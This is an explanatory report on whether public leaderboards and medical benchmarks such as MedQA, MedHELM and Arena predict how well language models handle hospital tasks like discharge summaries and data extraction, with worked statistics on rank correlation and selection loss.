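# Do leaderboard rankings of language models predict how well they do specific clinical tasks?

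## How models are ranked, and what it means for a ranking to predict

A hospital choosing a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's next clinician what happened during a stay, can look up several public rankings, which have different leaders. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first for text on Arena (2026), a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. In February 2026, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5 as the leader on MedHELM, Stanford researchers' ranking of models on medical tasks. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) cites a score of 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview on MedQA, a set of questions from doctors' licensing exams, which is higher than human experts' score.

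The rankings differ partly because a list from February cannot include a model released in the autumn. But dates do not explain all of the difference. On MedHELM, GPT-5 came first with 0.703 and OpenAI's o4-mini second with 0.697, while Arena ranks GPT-5, at its high setting, 113th and o4-mini 185th. The hospital needs to know whether any of these positions predicts the quality of its discharge summaries.

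A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Given a patient's record and an instruction, it can write a summary, answer a question or fill in a form. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), the university's announcement of MedHELM, divides a benchmark into four elements: a context, a prompt, a reference response and a metric. In one item, the context is a note about a 70-year-old man with badly controlled blood pressure, unstable clotting results and an earlier bleed that needed a transfusion. The prompt asks for his HAS-BLED score, a count of risk factors for serious bleeding. The reference response is 4 (one point for each of those three problems and one for his age), and the metric is exact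 match, so an answer of 3 scores zero. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by users' votes.

### Exam questions

Many medical leaderboards use benchmarks made up of multiple-choice or short-answer exam questions. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) surveys several leaderboards, including the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, which reports accuracy on four sources of questions: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medicine and biology parts of MMLU, a general test.

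Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled MedQA from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. Most describe a patient. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days; he recently had unprotected sex, and his urine contains white blood cells but grows nothing in culture. The model must pick the most likely cause from four options. The correct answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The best system of 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) reported in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* that Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 67.6%. o1-preview has since scored 96%, so even a much better model could score only slightly higher.

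MedMCQA contains questions from India's entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) kept 193,155 questions in 21 subjects after cleaning. The questions average about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 117 in MedQA, and focus more on isolated facts. One question is "Which of the following ultrasound findings has the highest association with aneuploidy?" (an abnormal number of chromosomes). The answer is cystic hygroma, a fluid-filled swelling. The dataset has a test set of 6,150 questions and a development set of 4,183. Sayed and Schuldt give the size of the testing subset as 4,183, which matches the development set, so two published MedMCQA scores may not be based on the same questions.

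*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of research articles rather than from an exam. One question is whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. In the statin study, 16% of treated patients developed the arrhythmia, compared with 33% of the others, so the answer is yes. Two annotators labelled 1,000 such items by hand, and 500 of them make up the test set. Always answering yes would score about 55%, and a single human reader scored 78%.

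*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. Singhal and colleagues picked six subjects for medical use (anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, college biology, medical genetics and professional medicine), which have 1,089 test questions in total. In one anatomy question, the model has to identify the organ that controls body temperature, sleep and appetite (the hypothalamus). The professional medicine questions come from practice material for the US licensing exam, so they test much the same thing as MedQA.

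A computer can instantly mark answers to all four benchmarks against a key, so they are cheap to run on every new model. None requires the model to write a paragraph. Only PubMedQA supplies a document to read, a research abstract of about 240 words, which is very different from a patient's chart.

### Users' votes

A preference ranking is based on people's choices between two models' answers to the same prompt. The best known is Arena, which started in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, sees two answers side by side, labelled A and B, and can continue the conversation if the choice is hard. The visitor then presses one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only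 votes cast before the reveal count.

The platform chooses which two models to compare. *Chatbot Arena*, its founding paper (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), describes showing closely matched models more often because they take the most votes to tell apart. Companies can enter unreleased models under codenames. Arena's policy (2026), last updated on 30 April, requires at least one publicly available model in every battle and two in at least a fifth of battles. If a company releases a codenamed model, the site marks the model's score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

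By January 2024 Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on some 50 models. Its ranking of 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and is based on 9.2 million votes. Arena also uses subsets of the votes to rank models by field. The ranking for software and IT services, based on 3.1 million votes (Arena, 2026), has the same leader as the main list, but the lead is one point instead of seven. MedArena, a separate site, collects clinicians' votes in a similar way. In Arena's 2024 data, the average prompt was 95 tokens long and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. A hospital stay of a few days produces far more text than that, and a discharge summary has to draw on all of it.

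### Imitations of clinical work

A clinical task suite is a collection of benchmarks that imitate work done in care, such as note writing, extraction or coding, often with real records. Examples include MedHELM and Harvard Medical School's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)*, which has 87 tasks in nine languages. *MedBench v5* (2026) contains a task close to what the hospital wants, in which the model turns a conversation between doctor and patient into an outpatient record, an admission note or a discharge summary. The score combines recall, the share of the expected content that appears in the output, with a grade from a model judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. The match is still loose, because a real discharge summary condenses days of notes, results and prescriptions by many people, not a single conversation.

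Suites often include exam questions too. MedBench v5 has a multiple-choice section, and *Medmarks* (2026), another medical suite, includes MedMCQA. Version 4.0.0 of MedHELM contains 1,000 MedQA questions, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* marks as saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the questions barely distinguish between them. A buyer who uses the overall ranking of such a suite to judge clinical work is therefore relying partly on exam scores.

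### From many results to one order

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average their scores. This works well enough when every score is a percentage of correct answers, but badly when one benchmark measures accuracy and another measures the similarity of two texts, because the benchmark whose scores vary most then dominates the average.

MedHELM's published ranking instead uses the mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a given model beats on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. GPT-5's 0.703 means that it came out ahead in about 70% of these comparisons, not that 70% of its answers were right.

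Average score and mean win rate can rank the same models in opposite orders. If model X scores 80, 80 and 50 on three benchmarks and model Y scores 78, 78 and 70, Y has the better average, 75.3 to 70. But X has the better mean win rate, 0.67 to 0.33, because it scores higher on two of the three benchmarks and win rate ignores the margins. Win rates also depend on which other models are in the list. If two weak models that score 60 on everything are added, X stays at 0.67 while Y rises to 0.78 and ranks first. With either method, a good overall figure can hide a poor result on one task, as Sayed and Schuldt point out, and that may be the only result that matters to a hospital that needs a model for that task.

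Votes need different treatment, since no visitor compares all the models. Arena uses a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the idea in words: when people choose between two options, the probability of picking one is proportional to its utility. If the utilities of models A and B are u and v, A wins with probability u / (u + v). Writing each utility as a power of e, so that u = e^a and v = e^b, gives the usual form:

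P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the two models' coefficients. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The probability depends only on the difference between them, so the statistician can fix one model's coefficient at any value. A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the recorded votes most likely. Chiang and colleagues give less weight to each vote on a pair that the site shows often, so that the site's choice of pairs does not bias the result.

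The published ratings are these coefficients rescaled so that, as in chess, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On this scale, Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over the second model corresponds to winning 51% of their direct contests, and its 34-point lead over the fifteenth to winning 55%. The ratings also have a margin of error. In a worked example on a public sample of votes, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* estimates Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating at 1,124, with a 95% interval from about 1,118 to 1,131. Chiang and colleagues proposed a cautious rule that sets a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. With intervals of that width, two models 7 points apart would share a rank. The November list nevertheless numbers its models consecutively, and two with the same rounded score of 1,512 are ranked third and fourth.

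### The tasks, and what a good output is

Hospitals want these models mostly for reading and writing. Five tasks come up again and again, and a good result looks different in each.

| Task | What the model receives | What a good output is |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note | A transcript of the consultation | Every clinically relevant statement under the right heading, and nothing that nobody said |
| Discharge summary | Notes, results and prescriptions from the whole stay | A short, accurate account of diagnoses, treatment and changed medicines, with the follow-up the next clinician has to arrange |
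| Data extraction | Notes or reports and a list of fields | The exact value for each field, and a blank where the record has none |
| Coding | The record of a visit or stay | All the diagnosis and procedure codes that the record supports, and no others |
| Reply to a patient | The patient's message, sometimes with the record | A correct and safe answer to the actual question, in words the patient understands, with a clear direction to urgent care where needed |

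A program can check answers in extraction and coding, as it can in an exam. The other three tasks have no single right answer. Two very different discharge summaries, for example, can both be good. Older automatic metrics count the words that an output shares with a reference text. They are unreliable because, as Stanford HAI points out, a summary can match the reference almost word for word and still leave out, or wrongly add, the word "fever". People can judge quality better, but they are expensive. For replies to health questions from the public, Singhal and colleagues had clinicians rate each answer on twelve points, including agreement with scientific consensus, the likelihood and extent of possible harm, and missing content.

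Their results also show that a model can score well on an exam and still do poorly on a clinical task. In 2022 Flan-PaLM had the best published scores on the multiple-choice sets, yet clinicians found only 61.9% of its long answers to be in line with scientific consensus, against 92.9% of answers by clinicians. Further tuning on a few examples from clinicians produced Med-PaLM, which reached 92.6%. So Flan-PaLM already had most of the knowledge, but nobody could have told from its exam scores that it would use that knowledge poorly. The comparison covers only the level of scores within one family of models, now four years old, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether the *order* of models on an exam matches their order on a task.

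### Predictive validity and selection loss

Whether leaderboard rankings predict performance on clinical tasks is a question of predictive validity, which is how well a score on one measure forecasts performance on another that matters. A related idea, construct validity, is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Stanford HAI compares judging clinical readiness by exams alone to judging a driver by the written test on traffic rules. This is a fair criticism of the exams' construct validity, since answering questions is not driving, but it leaves their predictive validity open. If the people who study hardest for the written test also drive most carefully, the test will identify good drivers even though it doesn't measure driving. Similarly, exam scores could predict which models write good summaries if both depend on some general ability. Settling the question requires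 data from the same models on both measures. The answer may also differ by task, so a ranking might predict performance fairly well on extraction but poorly on patients' messages.

Researchers usually summarize such data with a rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It ranges from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. Kim and Yoon relied mainly on rank correlations because the clinical studies they pooled had scored their models on many different scales, and changing the scale does not change the order of the models.

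Spearman's ρ works from differences in position. With n models and no ties, let d be the difference between a model's two positions:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ compares two rankings of n models. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order minus the number that they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2.

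Suppose an exam ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, and clinicians who review the models' discharge summaries rank them B, A, D, C, E. Four models differ by one place and E by none, so the sum of d² is 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Eight of the ten possible pairs are in the same order in both lists, and two (A with B, and C with D) are reversed, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A hospital that buys the exam's top model would get A rather than B, the best model for its summaries, even though most readers would call these correlations strong agreement.

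τ has a plain meaning that ρ lacks. Let s be the share of pairs in the same order. Without ties, the share in opposite orders is 1 − s, and τ is the difference between them: τ = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. Hence

s = (1 + τ)/2

In the example, s is 0.8, which equals ρ only by coincidence. The formula is useful for checking published figures. A τ of 0.5 means that the ranking orders three out of four pairs correctly, and a τ of 0 means that it does no better than chance.

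Neither coefficient measures how much worse the chosen model is than the best one available. This gap in performance on the real task is the selection loss. Suppose performance is the share of draft summaries that a reviewer would sign without correction, and a hospital chose A over B because of the ranking. If B's share is 90% and A's is 89%, the hospital has lost one percentage point, which it can ignore. If A's share is 70% instead, it has lost twenty. Both cases give the same ρ and τ, because neither the leaderboard order nor the order on the task has changed.

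The loss can also fall to zero while the correlation stays the same. If the clinicians' order had been A, C, B, E, D, then ρ would again be 0.8 and τ 0.6, but the top model on the exam would also have been the clinicians' top model, so the loss would be zero. If their order had been A, E, D, C, B, then ρ would be exactly 0, and a hospital that followed the exam ranking would still have bought the best model. A correlation covers the whole list, including models that no hospital would consider, whereas the loss depends only on the model the hospital buys and the best model that its budget, privacy rules and existing contracts allow.

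## Four views on how far a ranking should guide the choice

A hospital can't test all 427 models on Arena's November list, so it needs a way to narrow the list. Researchers disagree about how much a public ranking can help. Some would draw up a shortlist from almost any serious benchmark. A second group trusts only rankings built from clinical tasks, a third trusts only rankings built from clinicians' votes, and a fourth would decide by testing models on the hospital's own records. The views overlap, so a hospital could use one to draw up its shortlist and another to make its final choice.

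### General ability carries over

Writing a discharge summary, finding a dose in a note and answering a patient's message all require a model to read closely, follow instructions and know some medicine. People who hold the first view expect these skills to improve together as developers build larger and newer models. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern on clinical text, where larger and newer models generally scored higher. On this view, any benchmark hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones should roughly predict how well they do clinical work, even if its questions look nothing like that work.

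A filter also needs less accuracy than a final choice. In the earlier example of five models, B ranked second on the exam but wrote the best summaries. A hospital that shortlisted the exam's top two models and compared their summaries would choose B, with zero selection loss.

Cost is another reason to filter. In *Taxonomy Portraits* (2025), Nagarajan, Klotzman and colleagues, most of them at the Californian hospital system Rady Children's Health, note that health care organizations have small operating margins and ask for objective ways to identify viable models. They grouped 33 medical models by how similar their scores were on two public leaderboards, one medical and one general. Even some critics of benchmarks accept using them as a filter. In *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026), Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue that benchmark results often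 show very little about whether a system is ready for patients, but they would still use them to find candidates. One of them, Nigam Shah, also helped build MedHELM.

Their paper nonetheless contains a serious objection to filtering. Some systems with modest benchmark results have brought clinical benefits, while others with high scores have failed in practice. A filter would remove the modest scorers before a local test could show whether they work. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general rankings to the 44th on medical tasks, and concludes that general benchmarks "cannot reliably predict medical task capabilities". The medical comparison included only nine models, so the 44th percentile means sixth place. That drop is a problem for a buyer who simply takes the top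 general model, but much less of one for a buyer who picks several to test.

### Realistic tasks, ranked once for everyone

People who hold the second view also want a shared ranking, but not one based on exams. The MedHELM paper finds three faults in exam benchmarks. Their questions describe tidy, invented cases, so the model never has to find the relevant details in a record. Only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care use real patient records, which contain contradictions and local shorthand. And 64% focus on licensing exams and diagnosis, although staff also spend a lot of time on billing codes, letters to insurers and discharge instructions.

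The remedy assumes that researchers can list the work of a hospital and sample from the list. The MedHELM team drafted 98 tasks, asked 29 clinicians to check them, and ended with 121 tasks in 22 subcategories. The clinicians rated the draft's coverage at 4.21 out of 5. If the list covers most of what staff do, and the benchmarks imitate those tasks well, one set of results should be useful to every hospital, so none has to build its own test. Fourteen of the 37 datasets stay private, partly to keep them out of the models' training data.

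Wu, Gu and colleagues add that only an automatic test can keep pace with new models, which appear every week, because clinical trials are slow and expensive and cannot cover every use. They built BRIDGE entirely from health records, case reports and online consultations between patients and doctors, with no exam questions. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) contrasts scores of about 92 on medical exams with a best score of 44.8 on BRIDGE. The BRIDGE score averages different metrics over 87 tasks, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers, and the gap does not show that models rank in a different order on BRIDGE than on exams. The gap does suggest that BRIDGE leaves more room for models to differ than an exam on which most of them get nearly full marks.

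The builders of these suites disagree about what is realistic. The MedHELM paper criticizes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, because its rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious answers like those a telephone advice line might give, while clinicians want an assistant that helps with their work. Wu, Gu and colleagues criticize MedHELM for mixing exam and literature questions with a limited amount of record data.

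A hospital that needs a model for one task has a more practical objection, which is that an overall rank averages that task with everything else. In MedHELM, 15 of the 22 subcategories contain a single benchmark, so the suite may cover discharge work or patient messages with very little material. *CardioBench* (2026), a test built on heart patients' records, warns against reducing performance to one number and notes that patients, documentation habits and workflows differ between institutions. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a similar test for lung disease, flags unsafe output separately because an aggregate score can dilute such flags, so a model that writes one dangerous letter in 100 may still have an excellent average.

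In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) doubt that better tasks alone can close the gap between evaluation and deployment, which was 61 percentage points in one study they cite. They trace such gaps to two kinds of unstated assumption. Task assumptions are about the work itself, such as assuming that users ask one clear question, when real users ramble and come back with more. Outcome assumptions are about what the score represents, such as assuming that a highly rated summary leads to better follow-up. In the full version of the paper, *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), they argue that even the best-designed benchmark cannot settle some of these assumptions.

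### Clinicians as the judges

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, propose that the people who use the answers should judge them. They found that only about a third of the questions clinicians asked on the MedArena site resembled the factual recall that exams test. Many of the others concerned treatment, documentation or how to explain something to a patient. They also argue that a fixed benchmark goes out of date when a guideline changes or a regulator approves a new drug, while clinicians voting on the site keep asking current questions. Finally, a working doctor notices at once whether an answer has a suitable tone and the right amount of detail, which a program with an answer key does not measure.

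This argument does not apply to Arena, where anyone can vote. MedArena checks the credentials of its American users through a professional network or their national provider number. It also includes only commercially available models, so a company cannot enter private versions tuned to win votes.

Wu, Wu and colleagues concede that a persuasive but incorrect answer may win. This is a serious weakness for discharge summaries. If a draft omits that the ward stopped a patient's blood thinner, a reader who has not seen the chart cannot notice the omission, and may well prefer that draft because it is shorter and clearer. Voters also cannot supply the chart, because MedArena asks users not to submit identifiable patient information. The votes may therefore be a better guide to questions a doctor would ask a colleague than to work that depends on a full record.

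### The buyer's own task and records

Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, reject the idea that a general-purpose model should get a general-purpose evaluation. Patients, note-writing habits, treatment protocols and ideas of what counts as a benefit vary between hospitals and change over time, so a good result elsewhere may not hold locally. Their example is a tool that predicts sepsis, made by Epic, a supplier of health record software. When outside researchers tested it, its AUROC was 0.63, far below the advertised figure. The AUROC is the chance that the tool gives a patient who has sepsis a higher risk score than one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The tool was not a language model, but a hospital that relied on a language model's published results would run the same kind of risk.

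Bielick and colleagues also cite stress tests from *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), in which leading models gave correct answers even without the inputs they should have needed, but failed after small changes to the prompt. A hospital's prompts and half-finished notes contain many such variations. *RESPClinBench* concludes that an institution should test the exact model version and settings it plans to use, and test again after every update.

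Some would require more than a local test. In *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* (2023), Thirunavukarasu called exam scores an unvalidated surrogate for clinical aptitude. He argued that only randomized trials could justify deployment, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a system might affect care. That standard suits a chatbot that advises patients on its own better than a tool whose drafts a doctor corrects and signs.

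Many hospitals can't do local testing well. Bielick and colleagues report that among 2,425 American hospitals that use predictive models, 61% evaluate accuracy locally, and that poorer and rural hospitals do so less often. Small tests are also unreliable. Suppose reviewers would accept 85% of one model's drafts and 80% of another's. If a hospital checks 50 independent drafts from each, the weaker model will match or beat the stronger one about three times in ten. Bielick and colleagues reply that hospitals could pool their data, that vendors should supply ready-made testing tools, and that a hospital that can't test a system safely should perhaps not use it. This is a reasonable position on who should pay for testing, but it doesn't help a small hospital that has to choose a model this year.

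### Construct validity and a test on hospital records

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue against taking rankings on trust. They note that researchers often treat a high score on MedQA as evidence that a model "encodes medical knowledge". Such knowledge is a construct, a trait that nobody can observe directly. Depression is also a construct, so psychologists have to infer it from answers to a questionnaire and show that the inference is sound.

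A test has to do more than look right. Researchers have compared doctors' licensing scores with their later performance, and examiners have refined the exams over decades. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the same exams work the same way for language models. Researchers need to check whether they do, and psychology already has the methods, which Alaa and colleagues illustrate with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s.

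Criterion validity, which includes predictive validity, is how well the scores agree with an outside outcome, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Content validity is how well the items cover the subject. A 1982 review found that the inventory properly covered six of the nine symptoms in the diagnostic manual of the time, partly covered two and missed agitation. Construct validity in the narrow sense requires the scores to agree with other measures of depression and not with measures of unrelated traits. Since the psychologist Samuel Messick's work in the 1980s, all of these have been treated as evidence for construct validity in a broad sense.

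Medicine suits these methods because hospitals keep detailed records of real decisions. Alaa and colleagues tried this with MedQA at a large academic medical centre. For each question, they searched the hospital's notes for ten cases in which a doctor had recorded the correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, under "Assessment and Plan". Then they measured each model's accuracy on the exam questions and on the matched cases. They also calculated α, the model's accuracy on only those cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly.

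| Model | Hospital cases | MedQA | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLLama | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Biomerge | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Orpomed | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on MedQA. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two accuracies modest, but their figures give a Spearman's ρ of about −0.04, which is effectively zero. The two rankings agree on the order of 9 of the 20 untied pairs of models. A hospital that chose the MedQA leader, PMY MedLLama, would have had a selection loss of 12 percentage points compared with Llama 3, which came sixth of seven on MedQA. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which may explain its low score. Without GPT-4, the rankings still agree on only half of the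 untied pairs.

The figures for α are kinder to the exam than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They compare α with a model's accuracy on all the hospital cases, find little improvement, and conclude that a correct exam answer is a weak predictor. But the accuracy on all cases already includes the cases that α covers. A fairer comparison is with the cases whose exam question the model got *wrong*. Let m be the MedQA accuracy, r the accuracy on all hospital cases and β the accuracy on those remaining cases. If every question has the same number of cases, then

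r = mα + (1 − m)β, so β = (r − mα) / (1 − m)

For PMY MedLLama, β is (0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45) / 0.25, or about 0.09, compared with an α of 0.45. This model was about five times as likely to be right about a real patient when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. For GPT-4 the difference is tiny, 0.29 compared with about 0.26. So for some models the exam predicts which cases they will get right, even though it doesn't predict which model is best.

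One test of seven models, none of them current, can't settle the question. The matching is also crude, as Alaa and colleagues admit, because two patients on the same drug may pose very different problems. They offer two explanations for the poor result. First, MedQA lists the possible answers, unlike a patient's chart, and the models' accuracy fell when the researchers added more options to the exam questions. Second, real notes mention far more medical concepts than exam cases do, and many are irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also leans towards diagnosis, and treatment makes up a smaller share of its questions than of real notes.

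Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to check public benchmarks against their own records, rather than each rely on a private test. Hospitals would publish only the validity scores, so they wouldn't have to share patient data. Developers could then use the benchmarks that the most hospitals had confirmed. Alaa and colleagues would put suites such as MedHELM through the same check, because these also contain design choices that may be wrong. A local test can have the same problem, since a hospital might score its drafts with a metric as unreliable as word overlap.

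Two other papers take up this demand. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and offers a checklist for construct validity. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, offers a 46-point checklist for medical benchmarks.

### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

All four views so far assume that a model should be judged by its final output. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective in *PLOS Medicine*, that this is no longer enough for agents, which gather information, use tools and decide what to do next. For example, an agent assessing a patient with abdominal pain in an emergency department might reach the correct diagnosis after ordering a needless scan or skipping the questions that rule out an emergency. A benchmark with one reference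 answer would still give it full marks.

They also propose scoring whether each action makes sense at that point, whether the agent avoids unsafe steps (such as recommending a drug without checking for contraindications), and whether it avoids unnecessary tests and costs. Since good doctors often take different routes, a panel of experts would define a range of acceptable ones. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* (November 2026) supports accepting a range. It examines 39 medical benchmarks and finds that many still compare the output with a single reference, which cannot distinguish a well-reasoned alternative from a mistake, or sound reasoning from a lucky match.

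Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks would be expensive to build, and that agents might learn to raise the new scores without becoming more useful. How much a buyer needs these benchmarks depends on the product. A model that receives a complete record and returns a draft takes few steps worth scoring, but an agent that chooses which notes to open can miss the important one, and a reviewer who reads only the finished summary may not notice.

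### Where the views part

Five questions of fact divide these views, and a hospital's choice depends on the answers.

1. Does skill at exam questions carry over to writing notes and summaries? The first view needs it to, at least well enough to separate good models from poor ones. The test by Alaa and colleagues covered diagnoses and drugs, not documentation, and they would not expect even a valid test of diagnosis to predict how well a model summarizes.

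2. Do votes track quality? If clinicians reliably prefer the more accurate answer, a preference ranking is a cheap guide to quality. If they often prefer a fluent answer with an error in it, the ranking could steer a hospital towards the more dangerous model.

3. Does a suite's overall rank hold for a single task? A hospital that wants discharge summaries gains nothing from a model's strength in billing codes. If models keep roughly the same order from task to task, the overall rank will do, and otherwise the buyer needs the result for its own task.

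4. Do medical models need separate rankings? Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, describes a dispute over a *Nature Medicine* paper in which general-purpose models beat specialist products such as OpenEvidence on popular medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence objected that contamination, meaning the models' earlier exposure to the questions, made those benchmarks unreliable. MedArena can't help here, because OpenEvidence offers no connection through which the site could include it.

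5. Can a hospital test well enough by itself? The fourth view fails in practice if a typical hospital's sample is too small, or its reviewers too inconsistent, to pick the better of two good models. In that case a public ranking with known flaws might still lead to a better purchase than a local test.

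## How closely exam scores track clinical performance, and what is left among the best models

Alaa and colleagues tested seven models on one hospital's records. Kim and Yoon, of Seoul National University Hospital, used much broader evidence, comparing 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies with the models' benchmark scores. The Spearman correlation between MedQA scores and clinical performance was 0.59. A correlation of that size helps separate strong models from weak ones, but it helps much less in ranking the best models of 2026, because they all get nearly full marks on MedQA.

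### Pooling 168 studies

Kim and Yoon searched for papers from January 2023 to 10 January 2025 and found 19,322. They used Microsoft's Phi-4 model to help screen abstracts and full texts, and extracted the results by hand. They kept only studies that compared at least three language models, and dropped tests with fewer than 20 items. From each study they took one score per model and task, usually for the simplest prompting method, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. The resulting dataset covers 195 tasks. About half of the results concern diagnosis or general clinical knowledge, and most of the others concern treatment, long-term management, patients' questions or extracting facts from text. The study has no named category for note writing or summarization.

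Kim and Yoon also collected benchmark scores for the same models from papers, technical reports and developers' documentation. For the nine medical benchmarks (MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and six MMLU subjects), 42.4% of the scores were missing. They filled the gaps with a method called multiple imputation by chained equations, which starts by putting the median score in every gap. It then predicts each benchmark's missing scores from the model's scores on the other benchmarks, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and repeats this until the values settle, for up to 50 rounds.

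Kim and Yoon checked their method by hiding 10% of the known scores and predicting them, with an average error of 2.04 points. The medical scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so an error of 2 points rarely changes the order of a mixed group of models, but it could easily reorder the leading ones. The gaps also matter less for MedQA, where far fewer than 42.4% of the scores were missing. They had real MedQA scores for 129 of 138 models, compared with 60 to 64 for each MMLU subject.

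For each task, they correlated the models' clinical results with their benchmark scores, then averaged the correlations across tasks, giving somewhat more weight to tasks with more test items. MedQA had the highest average correlation, with a ρ of 0.588 and a τ of 0.520. By the formula s = (1 + τ)/2, MedQA ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order as the clinical results did. The ρ was only 0.390 for PubMedQA and 0.297 for MMLU anatomy.

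Two tests with no medical content tracked clinical performance about as well as MedMCQA, which is entirely medical and had a ρ of 0.539. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a ρ of 0.540, and HumanEval, a programming test, had 0.524. This supports the view that general ability carries over to clinical tasks, and much of a medical exam's predictive power seems to come from measuring that ability.

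The benchmarks agree with one another more closely than with clinical results. MedQA's average ρ was 0.81 with other medical benchmarks and 0.87 with general ones, and its ρ with MedMCQA was 0.95. Comparing ρ values understates the agreement with clinical results, because the benchmark correlations cover dozens of models and the clinical ones cover three or four, and the number of models affects the average ρ but not the average τ. MedQA's average τ was 0.66 with medical benchmarks and 0.70 with general ones, which means that on average 83% to 85% of pairs of models were in the same order on MedQA and another benchmark, compared with 76% for MedQA and clinical results.

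### Large differences between tasks

Kim and Yoon also broke the MedQA result down by type of task. Their breakdowns cover 94 of the 195 tasks. The last column of the table gives s, calculated from their values of τ.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | ρ | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 81% |
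| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 73% |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 60% |

MedQA scores best predict performance on the tasks that most resemble MedQA. This pattern also appears when tasks are grouped by the source of their questions. The average ρ was 0.76 for tasks built from board examinations for certifying specialists, 0.66 for quizzes from textbooks and teaching websites, 0.58 for patients' frequent questions, and 0.54 for short written cases (clinical vignettes).

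Information extraction is one of the most common tasks a hospital might buy a model for, but MedQA scores correctly predict which of two models will do it better only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This weak relationship makes sense because finding the dose in a note, for example, requires careful reading and an exact output format, but hardly any knowledge of disease.

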